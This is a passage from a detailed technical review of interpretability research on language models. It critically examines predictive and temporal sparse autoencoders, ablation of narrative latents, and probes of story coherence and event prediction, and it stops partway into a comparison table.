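In Lubana and colleagues' examples, clustering the standard codes grouped the words by the misleading reading, while the predictive codes linked them by the correct one. For a larger test, GPT-5 wrote 50 garden-path sentences and an unambiguous control for each. Some controls replaced a word ("The sailors man the boat"), and others added punctuation ("The old train, the young fight").

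The researchers averaged the codes within the subject, verb and object of each sentence, then compared the averages. They reasoned that a reader cannot settle on the correct structure until the object appears, so the code must keep both readings available until then. If so, the verb should be about as similar to the subject in garden-path sentences as in controls, and more similar to the object than to the subject. The predictive code's similarities barely changed between the two kinds of sentence, while those of the standard SAEs and the novel code changed considerably.

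This is weak evidence of correct parsing, because a code that ignored grammar would also be unaffected by the ambiguity. Standard codes, in contrast, might change simply because "sailors" and "old" are different words. Separate results for the controls that only add punctuation would reduce this problem, since their words stay the same.

In a model that processes text from left to right, the code at the verb also cannot reflect the words that come after it. "The old man the boat" and "The old man smiled" begin with the same three words, so the model's activations at "man" are identical in both, and so are the codes, even though "man" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second. Only the codes at later words can reflect the correction, so a test of reanalysis should check whether those codes distinguish the two structures.

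### Speakers in a dialogue

Conversations have boundaries that need no annotation, because the speaker is known at every token. Lubana and colleagues used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection of exchanges between a user and an AI assistant. They took activations from the chat version of Gemma-2-2B but had trained all the SAEs on the base model, so they also tested whether the methods transfer to a related model.

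On a two-dimensional UMAP plot, only the predictive code clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. It also arranged tokens smoothly from early to late. In one conversation, its path had a tortuosity of about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the standard SAEs and the novel code.

Speaker and position are hard to tell apart here because most of the excerpts contain a single turn, in which the user writes first and the assistant answers. A code that tracked only position would still put the user's tokens at one end of the map and the assistant's at the other. Some excerpts have up to four turns, which could help distinguish the two. When the user writes again, the code should return to the user's region if it follows the speaker, but keep moving in the same direction if it follows position.

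### Random walks on a graph

The last test uses text whose only structure is the order of its words. Following a design by Park and colleagues, Lubana and colleagues placed nine unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car", on a three-by-three grid. They then moved at random between neighbouring squares for 500 steps and wrote down the word at each step. Because the words are unrelated, a model can learn which ones are neighbours only from the sequence. With enough context, Gemma-2-2B begins to predict the neighbours of the current word.

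A two-dimensional projection of the activations resembles the grid. The predictive code reproduced this layout clearly, while the standard SAEs and the novel code did so only partly. Averaging could again contribute to this result, because the most recent words in a walk are always close to the current one on the grid. A code that mixes them would place neighbouring words close together even if the model had learned nothing about the grid.

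Lubana and colleagues therefore also edited the model's activations. They replaced the last token's representation in the projection with that of a different word on the grid, then checked whether the model predicted that word's neighbours. Edits to the predictive code worked for four of the nine words, while edits based on standard SAEs essentially never worked. Two of the four words also responded to edits of the novel code, so the two codes were not fully separate.

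The edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they show that some directions in the predictive code affect what the model predicts from the order of earlier words. Nine words are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and random edits of the same size would be a useful baseline. The edits also change a whole code at once, so they do not show whether any single latent has such an effect.

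## Testing whether narrative latents affect the model's output

Liu and colleagues searched standard SAEs for latents that are more active in stories, then ablated those latents to see whether the models got worse at predicting and writing stories. They used public SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Scoring passages for narrativity

Piper and Bagga (2025), in *NarraDetect*, collected 13,543 passages of five sentences each from 18 genres, including novels, memoirs, legal contracts and court decisions. Three literature students rated 394 passages from the same genres on three dimensions, each from 1 to 5:

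- Agency is high if one or two characters run through the whole passage.
- Event sequencing is high if a reader could easily put "then" between the sentences.
- World building is high if a reader can imagine being in the place where things happen.

A passage's narrativity is the average of the three scores. Liu and colleagues removed 13 passages from the large collection because they were also in the human-rated set, then had three language models rate the remaining 13,530 on the same criteria. They used these passages to select latents and kept the 394 human-rated passages for testing. Each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.795 or higher on every dimension.

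The human scores cluster below 2 and above 4, so they mostly separate stories from other text. Grammar alone can make this distinction fairly well. Piper and Bagga trained a classifier only on parts of speech, without words or punctuation, and penalised it for using patterns that reveal the genre. It still reached an F1 score of 0.87. A latent for pronouns could therefore correlate with the narrativity scores without representing any event.

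### Selecting latents by correlation

For each latent, Liu and colleagues averaged the activation over all tokens of a passage and computed the rank correlation between this average and narrativity. They kept every latent with a correlation of 0.5 or more.

| Model | Latents searched | Latents selected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | about 393,000 | 695 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 426,000 | 2,529 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1,049,000 | 1,211 |

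The median passage has 104 words, and averaging a latent's values over a passage discards all information about when the latent was active. A latent with the values 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 on six tokens has the same average as one with the value 1 on all six, and moving the 6 to a different token doesn't change the average. The selection can find latents that mark story-like text, but it cannot show whether they follow a plot.

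The threshold also excludes latents for uncommon events. If a latent fires in a share p of the passages, all the passages where it is silent are tied. Its highest possible correlation is then about:

√(1 − (1 − p)³)

A latent that fires in 5% of passages can score only 0.38, even if those are the most narrative 5% and its strength ranks them perfectly. To reach 0.5, a latent must fire in at least 9% of passages. One that fires only when an object changes hands would probably fall short, however accurately it marked that event. But a latent that had one fixed value in the more narrative half of the passages and did not fire in the rest would score about 0.87, although it would ignore every difference within each half.

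The correlations are weaker within single genres. When Liu and colleagues removed differences between genres, the median correlation was 0.27 to 0.29 for the selected latents and zero for random latents.

### Ablation and prediction loss

To ablate the selected latents, Liu and colleagues subtracted each one's contribution from the activation at every token:

x′ = x − Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Here zⱼ is the latent's value and dⱼ is its decoder direction. The rest of the activation, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, stays the same, so the SAE's errors don't affect the result.

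Liu and colleagues then measured how much the ablation raised the model's prediction loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. If the model uses these latents for stories, the loss should rise more on passages with higher narrativity. The table gives the correlation between this rise and the human narrativity scores. It also includes individual feed-forward neurons, which they selected by the same rule.

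| Model | Selected latents | Random latents | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

In GPT-2 Small, neurons did as well as latents, although it took 2,534 neurons. In the two larger models, latents did clearly better.

The high correlations are good evidence that the models use the selected latents for prediction. They are weaker evidence that the latents represent narrative, because the way the latents were selected makes high correlations likely. Latents that are more active in stories contribute more to the activations there, so ablating them removes more. If the ablation removes a vector of length 10 from activations in a story and one of length 2 from activations in a contract, the loss will probably rise more on the story, whether the latents represent plot, pronouns or quotation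 marks.

The random sets don't control for how much ablation changes the activations. Each contained as many latents as the selected set, drawn from all layers, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the latents by layer or by the size of their contributions. In the GPT-2 SAEs, 32 of 32,768 latents are active at each token in each layer, so a random set of 695 contains on average 0.7 active latents per token across the whole model. For Gemma, the figure is about 15 across 26 layers. The selected latents have to fire in many passages to pass the threshold, so ablating them probably changes the activations far more than ablating a random set.

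A stricter control would use latents that are as active in stories as the narrative latents but vary little with a story's narrativity. It would remove a vector of the same length from these latents, at the same layer and token. If the loss rose just as much, the effect would come from the amount removed.

### Stories written without the latents

Liu and colleagues also had Gemma and Llama write texts with and without the selected latents. They left out GPT-2 Small because its texts were often incoherent. Half of the 900 prompts asked for a story and half for an explanation, on 90 topics such as a teacher or a broken promise. Two other language models rated the texts on the same three dimensions. The table shows the average change in score over all prompts.

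| Model | Latents ablated | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Selected | −1.86 | −1.40 | −1.27 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Selected | −1.53 | −1.20 | −1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

Three of the authors then compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories. In each pair, one story was written with the selected latents ablated and the other with a random set ablated, and the raters didn't know which was which. In 78 pairs, the majority found the random-ablation story more narrative. Random ablation barely changed Llama's scores, so the raters were in effect comparing damaged stories with nearly intact ones.

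Some of the damage wasn't specific to narrative. Without the selected latents, Llama sometimes replied only that it didn't know what to write, and other texts were repetitive. Repetition doesn't explain the whole effect, because the agency score still fell by 1.41 in Llama and 2.09 in Gemma after Liu and colleagues dropped every prompt for which any version of the text was highly repetitive. But other general damage, such as a weaker grasp of the prompt, can also make a text lose its story, and a repetition filter doesn't detect it. Ablating an equally active set of latents for something else, such as legal language, would show how much of the drop is specific to narrative.

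### Agency, events and world building

The three dimensions can be used to test whether some latents are specifically about events. Liu and colleagues assigned each selected latent to the dimension it correlated with most strongly, then ablated one group at a time. If the groups were separate, ablating each one should mainly lower the score on its own dimension.

The table gives the drop for story prompts. Scores cannot fall below 1, and agency started higher than the other two, so it could fall further. The percentages therefore give each drop as a share of the largest possible drop.

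| Model | Group ablated | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Agency (1,016 latents) | 2.48 (89%) | 1.96 (91%) | 1.60 (75%) |
| Gemma | Events (549) | 1.19 (43%) | 1.55 (72%) | 0.92 (43%) |
| Gemma | World (964) | 1.10 (39%) | 1.17 (54%) | 0.77 (36%) |
| Llama | Agency (416) | 2.38 (78%) | 2.02 (89%) | 1.57 (69%) |
| Llama | Events (414) | 0.99 (32%) | 1.59 (70%) | 0.91 (40%) |
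| Llama | World (381) | 0.45 (15%) | 0.64 (28%) | 0.44 (19%) |

Ablating the agency latents lowered event scores more than ablating the event latents did. The number of latents doesn't explain this, because Llama's agency and event groups are almost the same size. Ablating the world-building latents had no selective effect in either model and lowered event scores more than world-building scores.

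Liu and colleagues count the agency group as partly selective because it reduced agency the most, though event sequencing fell slightly more as a share of the possible drop. Only the event group affected its own dimension most by both measures.

The agency group may have such broad effects because it influences whether the model writes a story at all. In one example, Llama was asked for a story about repairing a bicycle. The intact model wrote about a rider who swerves to avoid a car and falls. Without the agency latents, it wrote repair instructions, which have no characters, few events and little setting, so all three scores drop together. Without the event latents, Llama still wrote about a boy with a flat tyre, but the text was mostly about what he wanted, and little happened. One would expect this kind of change from latents about events, though this is a single example.

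The dimensions are also hard to separate because they rise and fall together. In Llama's texts, the activity of the event latents correlated at 0.89 with event scores, but also at 0.84 with world building and 0.82 with agency. A small difference can thus decide a latent's group. In Gemma, three latents with similar labels are in different groups: "punctuation marks and sentence endings" in agency, "end punctuation in sentences" in events, and "punctuation and sentence-ending cues" in world building.

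The labels carry some information about the groups. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on two models to predict a latent's group from its Neuronpedia label, then tested it on the third. It scored 0.53 to 0.58, where chance is 0.33. The word "physical" appears in 19% of the labels for world-building latents but in only 2–3% of the others. So the groups differ somewhat in content, even if ablation doesn't separate their effects.

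### Story endings and questions

Tests with right and wrong answers measure a model's grasp of plot more directly than ratings do. Each XStoryCloze item has four sentences of a story and two possible endings, and the model's answer is the ending with the higher average log-probability per token. CosmosQA consists of questions about unstated causes and effects in personal blog posts. Liu and colleagues used OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, as a control without a story. The changes below are in percentage points.

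| Test | Model | Accuracy before | Selected latents ablated | Random latents ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze, English | Gemma | 82.7% | −11.6 | −2.6 |
| XStoryCloze, English | Llama | 85.0% | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| CosmosQA | Gemma | 42.6% | −6.2 | −3.4 |
| CosmosQA | Llama | 81.2% | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma | 69.4% | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama | 86.9% | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Ablating the selected latents made the models clearly worse at choosing story endings but had little effect on the science questions, so the ablation does not just make the models worse at everything. The models can still do much of the task without these latents. Gemma kept about two-thirds of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing on XStoryCloze, and Llama kept about four-fifths.

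The format of the tests may exaggerate the contrast. In XStoryCloze the model scores whole sentences of story prose, while in OpenBookQA it chooses a letter. CosmosQA also uses letters, so it is the fairer comparison. On that test, ablating the selected latents lowers the score by only 2.8 points more than ablating random ones in Gemma, and 1.6 in Llama. Its passages are also stories, so the selected latents are probably more active on them than on science questions, which would mean that ablation removes more. Asking two kinds of question about the same story would avoid this. One kind could depend on what happened earlier, such as where the key is now, and the other on a fact stated once, such as Owen being Ruth's brother.

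The effect also appeared in Russian, Chinese and Hindi in Gemma, where ablating the latents caused a drop 5.0 to 7.6 points larger than random ablation did. Llama showed no significant effect in any of the three languages. All the passages used to select latents were in English, so Gemma's latents cannot depend only on English words, though Llama's may.

### A test for order

More detailed ratings, such as the 11 dimensions in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), would not replace the missing timing information. A follow-up to the ablation study would need stories in which the order of events changes but the wording stays nearly the same.

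Swapping sentences, as in the earlier coat story, changes both the order in which events happen and the order in which the reader learns of them. Flashbacks can change one without changing the other. The following four versions all end with "That evening Owen took the coat."

| Version | Opening | Owen has the key |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ruth emptied the coat. Then she put the key in it. | Yes |
| B | Ruth put the key in the coat. Then she emptied it. | No |
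| C | Ruth put the key in the coat. Before that, she had emptied it. | Yes |
| D | Ruth emptied the coat. Before that, she had put the key in it. | No |

The latents' activations on the last sentence would show what they track. A latent that marks story-like text should be about equally active in all four versions. One that carries over content from the previous sentence should be more active in A and D, where that sentence mentions the key. A latent for flashbacks should be more active in C and D. Only a latent that follows the key should be more active in A and C.

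Ablating such latents could then test whether the model uses them when it continues "The key was in the". If it does, the probability of "coat" should fall in A and C, and by more than it does after removing vectors of the same length at the same layers. It should change little in B and D.

In longer stories, it again becomes hard to tell whether a latent tracks the plot or only position in the text. Pink and colleagues fitted their readout of position on a sequence of 60,000 random nouns, which has no plot. Measuring the candidate latents on such a sequence would reveal any that simply rise or fall with position.

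### Latents in a model trained to write books

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, looked for narrative latents without fixing the dimensions in advance. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books, teaching it to write a blurb and detailed plans before the chapters. They then trained an SAE on its activations, with 82,944 latents of which 64 are active at each token, and searched it in five steps:

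1. A language model read 3,600 generated samples and proposed labels for recurring patterns. Merging similar labels left 1,632.
2. A language model marked the tokens that expressed each label, and the researchers looked for latents that were active on or near those tokens.
3. A language model renamed each candidate latent according to the texts that activated it.
4. The researchers tested whether the latent made the model prefer a next word that fitted the new name, such as "conflict", over an alternative, such as "peace".
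5. They inspected short stretches of text around these tests, called traces, and rejected latents that mainly followed formatting or other unrelated patterns.

Six patterns remained. The support score is the average amount by which ablating the latent reduces the model's preference for the expected word, measured as a difference in logits. A score of s means the latent multiplies the odds of the expected word against the alternative by e^s.

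| Pattern | Support score | Odds multiplied by | Traces in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 0.847 | 2.33 | 79% of 24 |
| Immediate threat | 0.527 | 1.69 | 83% of 24 |
| Search for a hidden truth | 0.142 | 1.15 | 62% of 32 |
| Survival at a cost | 0.138 | 1.15 | 61% of 64 |
| Secret or uncanny discovery | 0.018 | 1.02 | 44% of 32 |
| General explanatory prose (several latents) | 0.016 | 1.02 | 53% of 216 |

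Only conflict and threat have a substantial effect. For the last two patterns, about half of the traces went in the expected direction, as we would expect if the latents had no consistent effect. Zierstek and colleagues describe explanatory prose as a broad mode of writing rather than a single concept.

Even for the conflict latent, the test measures only the effect on one next word. A latent that tracks words about danger would also make "conflict" more likely than "peace", even if it had no connection to the plot. The search also ranked candidate latents by their influence on such word choices, then tested them in a similar way, so some of the scores may be too high. Comparing them with the scores of random latents put through the same search would show by how much.

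Some of the latents' names fit the blurbs and plans better than the scenes. The conflict latent is active in prose that presents a premise and its stakes, as a blurb does, and the explanatory latents are active where the text sets out how alliances and conflicts develop. These latents may help the model describe a plot in advance, but this does not show whether they respond when the conflict breaks out in a chapter. The traces could help test this, because they give a value for every token and some latents stayed active over long passages, but Zierstek and colleagues did not compare them with event boundaries.

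### What probes find in stories

Linear probes have found information that depends more directly on earlier events. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues used 25 pairs of stories, 18 of them from a psychology experiment on reading. The two versions of each story share an introduction, an ending and one critical sentence, but differ in the situation before that sentence. In one pair, Tim puts on old faded jeans, which contradicts the story only in the version where he is about to go to a formal restaurant.

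Because the critical sentence is identical in both versions, its words cannot reveal the contradiction. The table gives the probes' accuracy at that sentence's last token and at the end of the story:

| Model | After the critical sentence | At the end of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96% | 82% |

Both versions of each story were in the same split, either training or test, so the probes could not succeed by memorising a story's topic. With only 50 stories, each counts for two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

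De Langis and colleagues point out that the probes may detect surprise instead of contradiction. All the models assigned the critical sentence a lower probability on average in the incoherent version. Probes also did better when an event clashed with its setting than when a character acted against an established trait, while human reading times showed no significant difference between the two. General knowledge about restaurants could help a probe detect the problem with Tim's jeans, but a reader can only know that Mary is a vegetarian from the story. Stories with surprising but consistent events would help separate the two explanations.

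The models made little use of this information when asked directly. Llama-3.1-8B rated the coherent stories 6.26 out of 7 for coherence and the incoherent ones 6.03, although a probe could tell them apart 85% of the time. Only Llama-3.1-70B rated the two groups very differently, at 6.47 and 4.61.

Probes can also predict what kind of event comes next. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. A language model then identified 23,355 events in the stories and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of events that had not yet begun.

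The probes predicted the next event with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.75, compared with 0.43 to 0.47 for a baseline that always predicts each label's frequency. They stayed above this baseline for at least four events ahead. But Jung and colleagues also trained predictors on a separate model's embeddings of the same text, and the probes clearly beat these only for the next event. The probes' predictions further ahead may therefore use what could be inferred from any good summary of the story so far.

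Jung and colleagues then steered one of the models, OLMo-3.1-32B, along the probe's direction for changes in relationships. Adding a strong version of this direction while the model wrote increased the share of such events, and subtracting it reduced the share, though the quality of the writing fell somewhat. The same method had no comparable effect in Gemma-4-31B, even though the probes predicted events well in that model.

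Both studies used whole activations, without an SAE. The ablation and book-writing experiments do not show that any latent carries the same information about whether a sentence contradicts an earlier one or what type of event will follow. Comparing a few latents with the full probe would test this, but would require more than the 25 story pairs. If each of the 16,384 latents in one layer of Gemma-2-2B were equally likely to be more active in either version of a story, about 33 would by chance be more active in the incoherent version in at least 20 of the 25 pairs.

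## Training latents to be smooth or to carry memory

The SAEs in the ablation experiments were trained without a temporal term, so nothing in their training favoured latents that stay on throughout a scene. Two methods add a temporal prior but still give each token one sparse code. The Temporal SAE, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in November 2025, trains some latents to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens. The Persistent SAE, which Luo and colleagues introduced in July 2026, gives every latent a memory that fades at its own learned rate. Temporal Feature Analysis, by contrast, carries context in a dense code.

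### A loss that compares neighbouring tokens

Bhalla and colleagues assume that a text has high-level properties, such as subject and intent, which stay nearly constant over a sequence, and low-level properties, such as a word's grammatical gender, which belong to single tokens. They divide a dictionary of about 16,000 latents to match, with 20% high-level latents and 80% low-level ones. On average, 20 latents are active per token. The training loss is:

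‖x − x̂(high)‖² + ‖x − x̂(all)‖² + α × contrast

The high-level latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and the low-level latents learn the remainder. Without the contrast term (weight α = 1), the model would be a Matryoshka SAE with two nested dictionaries.

The contrast term uses a batch of adjacent token pairs from many texts. For each token, it computes the cosine similarity s between the token's high-level code and the code of the token just before it, then does the same with the earlier tokens of all the other pairs. The loss is low if the token's own neighbour is the most similar:

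−log [exp(s with own neighbour) / sum of exp(s with each candidate)]

Training averages this over the batch and adds the same calculation in the other direction, from earlier tokens to later ones. With one pair from the bakery story and one from a tax form, three kinds of high-level code would give these totals:

| High-level code | Similarity within a text | Similarity across texts | Contrast term |
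|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the subject | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Changes completely with each word | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Never changes | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |

The comparison with other texts prevents the SAE from becoming smooth by ignoring its input. A code that never changes is perfectly smooth, but it does no better in this comparison than one that changes with every word.

The term favours any property that neighbouring tokens share and other texts lack. This includes a text's subject, but also its language, style and formatting. The term favours events less because two scenes from one story will rarely be in the same batch, so little pushes their codes apart. But it barely discourages codes from changing at an event boundary, because if events last 40 tokens, only one adjacent pair in 40 straddles a boundary.

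After training, the Temporal SAE encodes each token separately, as a standard SAE does. The prior affects only what the latents learned to detect.

### Probing for subject, source passage and part of speech

Bhalla and colleagues tested what the latents had learned using MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They encoded the last 20 tokens of each question and trained probes to predict each token's subject, source question and part of speech from its code. The probes used between one and 20 latents, or all of them. The Temporal SAE clearly beat the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on subject and source question, and did about as well on part of speech. The pattern was the same in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and on Wikipedia and web text.

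They then varied the training. The table shows how each change affected the accuracy of five-latent probes on Pythia.

| Change to training | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a random earlier token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| High-level share of 50% | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| High-level share of 10% | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Penalty on change, without other texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

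In the last row, the squared difference between neighbouring codes replaces the contrast term. Probes then predicted both the subject and the source question less accurately, so comparing with other texts provides a benefit that penalizing change alone does not.

In the first row, the comparison token is up to 24 tokens back instead of one. The gain of 0.11 on source question is large, but the test closely resembles the training task. Any two tested tokens from one question are at most 19 tokens apart, and the SAE has learned to give such pairs similar codes and to separate them from other texts. The subject label is a harder test because many questions share a subject, and comparing with more distant tokens brought no gain on it.

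Pairing each token with a more distant one during training could also make latents worse at following events. If events are 40 tokens long, a randomly chosen earlier token belongs to a different event about 31% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the adjacent token. Training would then push the codes of different events together much more often.

The two groups of latents specialise only partly. The high-level latents carry more information about subject and source question, but information about part of speech is spread equally across both groups. The nested loss makes this likely, because the high-level latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves and much of the activation reflects the current word.

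*Beyond Token Scale* independently tested a Temporal SAE with 65,536 latents trained on Qwen3.5-9B. Of the token-level SAEs, it was the best at finding another passage from the same document when the two passages shared few words, with the right passage among its top five candidates 64.1% of the time. But on texts without cue words such as "wait", its recall was below 5% for backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Backtracking is more like an event than a text's subject is, because it happens at a particular point and depends on what came before.

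### Reconstruction, smoothness and steering

The contrast term reduces reconstruction accuracy only slightly. In Bhalla and colleagues' results, the Temporal SAE explained 94% of the variance in Pythia and 75% in Gemma, while the two standard SAEs explained 95% and 75–76%. Luo and colleagues trained their own version and found a larger gap on Gemma, with 70% compared with 73% for BatchTopK. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the same idea to video, describes contrast and reconstruction as competing for a limited number of active latents. The weight on the contrast term therefore sets the trade-off between them.

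On the jump-based smoothness score, where lower is smoother, the Temporal SAE's high-level latents scored 0.09 in Pythia and 0.10 in Gemma, while its low-level latents scored 0.17 and 0.15. Over the whole dictionary it scored 0.12 and 0.13, about the same as standard SAEs, so training mostly moved smoothness into the high-level latents.

Bhalla and colleagues also divide each latent's high-frequency power by its low-frequency power. A latent that fires on a single token scores about 1, and one with a constant value scores 0. The high-level latents averaged 0.75, which suggests that many of them still fire only briefly. The inner 20% of the Matryoshka SAE's latents scored 0.77 without any temporal training. The difference was clearer on a wavelet-based measure, where the high-level latents scored 3.85 and the inner Matryoshka latents scored 7.94.

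The contrast term also did not reduce absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs that the general latent should cover. The average absorbed fraction was 0.24 for the Temporal SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, a small difference given the wide spread between cases.

To test steering, Bhalla and colleagues chose 30 concepts and increased the matching latent's value while Gemma generated text. Llama-3.3-70B graded each text from 0 to 3 on whether it contained the concept and, separately, on coherence. The Temporal SAE gave better combinations of the two grades than either their own Matryoshka SAE or a public one from Neuronpedia. When they steered strongly with a latent for medical case reports, the Temporal SAE still led to a readable case report, while the Matryoshka SAE led to text that broke down into repeated digits.

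Smoothness may not fully explain the steering result. Judging by their index numbers, 22 of the 29 Temporal SAE latents in the paper's list are high-level, but only 15 of the matching Matryoshka latents are in the inner 20%. Nested training tends to make inner latents more general, and general latents might steer better even if they aren't smooth. Choosing all the latents from each SAE's inner group would remove this difference.

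### A memory for each latent

In a Persistent SAE, the encoder works like that of a BatchTopK SAE and gives each token a sparse code a(t). Each latent then combines its new value with its previous state h(t − 1):

h(t) = λ · h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) · a(t)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the state h(t) instead of the token code a(t). Each latent has its own λ, which training can set between 0 and 0.999. If λ = 0, the latent has no memory and behaves as in a standard SAE. The factor 1 − λ keeps the state from growing without limit. For example, a latent with a constant token value of 5 approaches a state of 5 whatever its λ.

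Once the token value returns to zero, the state shrinks by a factor of λ at each token. It halves after log(0.5) / log(λ) tokens, which gives these half-lives:

| λ | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 693 |

A longer memory also responds more slowly. Suppose that a latent for rain has a token value of 5 on each of the 20 tokens in a rainy scene and 0 everywhere else. Its state would be:

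| Position | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the scene | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Tenth token | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| Last token | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.91 |
| Ten tokens after the scene | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

With λ = 0.99, the state is higher ten tokens after the rain has stopped than ten tokens into the scene. It can't switch off at an event boundary, because token values are never negative and the state keeps at least 99% of its previous value at each token. A latent with a long memory therefore suits a subject that lasts for pages better than a scene of a few sentences.

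Each latent's memory also holds only that latent's own past values, so it cannot combine "the key is in the coat" with "Owen took the coat" to conclude that Owen has the key. If a latent represents that conclusion, the language model must already have encoded it in the activation.

### How long the learned memories last

The training loss does not reward slowness, so a latent's λ rises only if carrying its value forward helps the SAE reconstruct later activations. In Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile about 0.44, so at least 95% of the latents have a half-life under one token. Memory can last longer in Gemma, but the five examples Luo and colleagues give from its slowest 1% of latents have half-lives of only about 3 to 8 tokens.

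The spread of λ hardly depended on the training set-up. Five initialisations of the coefficients gave medians of 0.134 to 0.142, and lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.12 to 0.15. When all latents had to share one λ, it settled near 0.04, but when each latent had its own, a minority became much slower. This is good evidence that latents differ in how useful their past values are.

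Larger models tended to have higher values, with the median rising from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may follow longer dependencies. But every SAE had 16,384 latents regardless of model size. A dictionary that is small for its model might learn more general latents, which could be slower for that reason alone. Training dictionaries of several sizes on one model would help separate these explanations.

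These short half-lives are compatible with the earlier finding that a latent's signal is still detectable after 512 tokens, because λ measures how much a past value adds when the current token's code already captures part of the signal. The context-correction test on standard SAEs suggests that most of this benefit comes from the last few tokens. The signal also fades quickly at first and then very slowly, while the state fades by the same proportion at every step. A single λ cannot fit both phases, so training probably fits it to the first few tokens.

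Luo and colleagues checked the learned values of λ against the language model's own activations, which the SAE's memory does not change. They sorted the latents into five groups by λ and measured how long the signal along their decoder directions lasted. In both models, the signal faded more slowly in groups with higher λ.

Fast latents fire more often on nouns, and slow latents on punctuation and conjunctions, after adjusting for how common each kind of token is. Slow latents could be carrying forward information that the model stores at the end of a clause, or the difference could just reflect sentence length or dialogue, as with the punctuation latent that correlated with narrativity.

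The labels for slow latents name broad subjects, such as cosmology or experiences of discrimination, while those for fast latents name short strings, such as "all of" or a database command. Luo and colleagues chose these examples from latents with high label scores. Fast latents had higher scores overall:

| Model | Slowest 1% | Fastest 50% | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
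| Gemma-2-2B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The scores are for the token code, not the state, so the gap doesn't show that the states of slow latents are harder to understand. A label such as "cosmology" may describe a slow latent's subject correctly but not be enough to predict which words of an astronomy article the latent will fire on.

### Finding the subject of spliced texts

Luo and colleagues also tested the Persistent SAE's states with the probe for identifying the subject of joined exam questions. The subjects were abstract algebra, astronomy, business ethics, computer security and European history. They varied how many latents the probe could use, adding them either in random order or from slowest to fastest. The table gives the AUC for Gemma.

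| Representation | Order | 1% of latents | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK code | Random | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK code, running average with λ = 0.9 | Random | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK code, λ learned afterwards | Slowest first | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE state | Random | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE state | Slowest first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

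The slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's latents, about 164 of them, hold nearly all the subject information that a probe can find in the full state. Adding memory to an already trained SAE did not concentrate the information this way, even when each latent learned its own λ. Subject information apparently collects in the slow latents only if the encoder is trained with the memory in place.

There is no sharp line between slow and fast latents. Luo and colleagues made two-dimensional maps of Pythia's states, in which the subjects were clearest with the slowest 1% of latents and gradually blurred as faster ones were added. This counts against a fixed split such as the Temporal SAE's 20% and 80%.

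The comparison with standard SAEs is less decisive than the 1% column suggests, because ranking by λ picks out informative latents while the BatchTopK latents are a random sample. Labels could also be used to choose a better 1% of the BatchTopK latents, but Luo and colleagues report label-based selection only for their own SAE. The advantage they demonstrate is that λ finds useful latents without labels.

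With all latents available, a simple running average of standard codes scores 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. The averages reconstruct poorly, but this matters only if the decoder has to use them. Someone who only wants to classify text could give the averages to a probe and keep the original codes for reconstruction.

### Smoothness scores that disagree

Both papers report smoothness for the Temporal SAE's two groups of latents. For the Persistent SAE, the table compares the states of the slowest 1% and the fastest 50%.

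| SAE | Source | Model | High-level or slow | Low-level or fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
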